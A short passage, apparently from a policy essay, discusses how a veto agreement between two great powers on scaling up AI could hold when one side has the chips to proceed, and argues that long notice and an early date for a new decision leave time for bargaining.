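Those tools would have much less effect on a great power that wanted to scale up after the other had vetoed it. It would have the chips to go ahead, and nobody could safely take them away. It would stay only while it considered a race more dangerous than waiting. Long notice and an early date for another decision would at least give the two governments time to bargain before it left.
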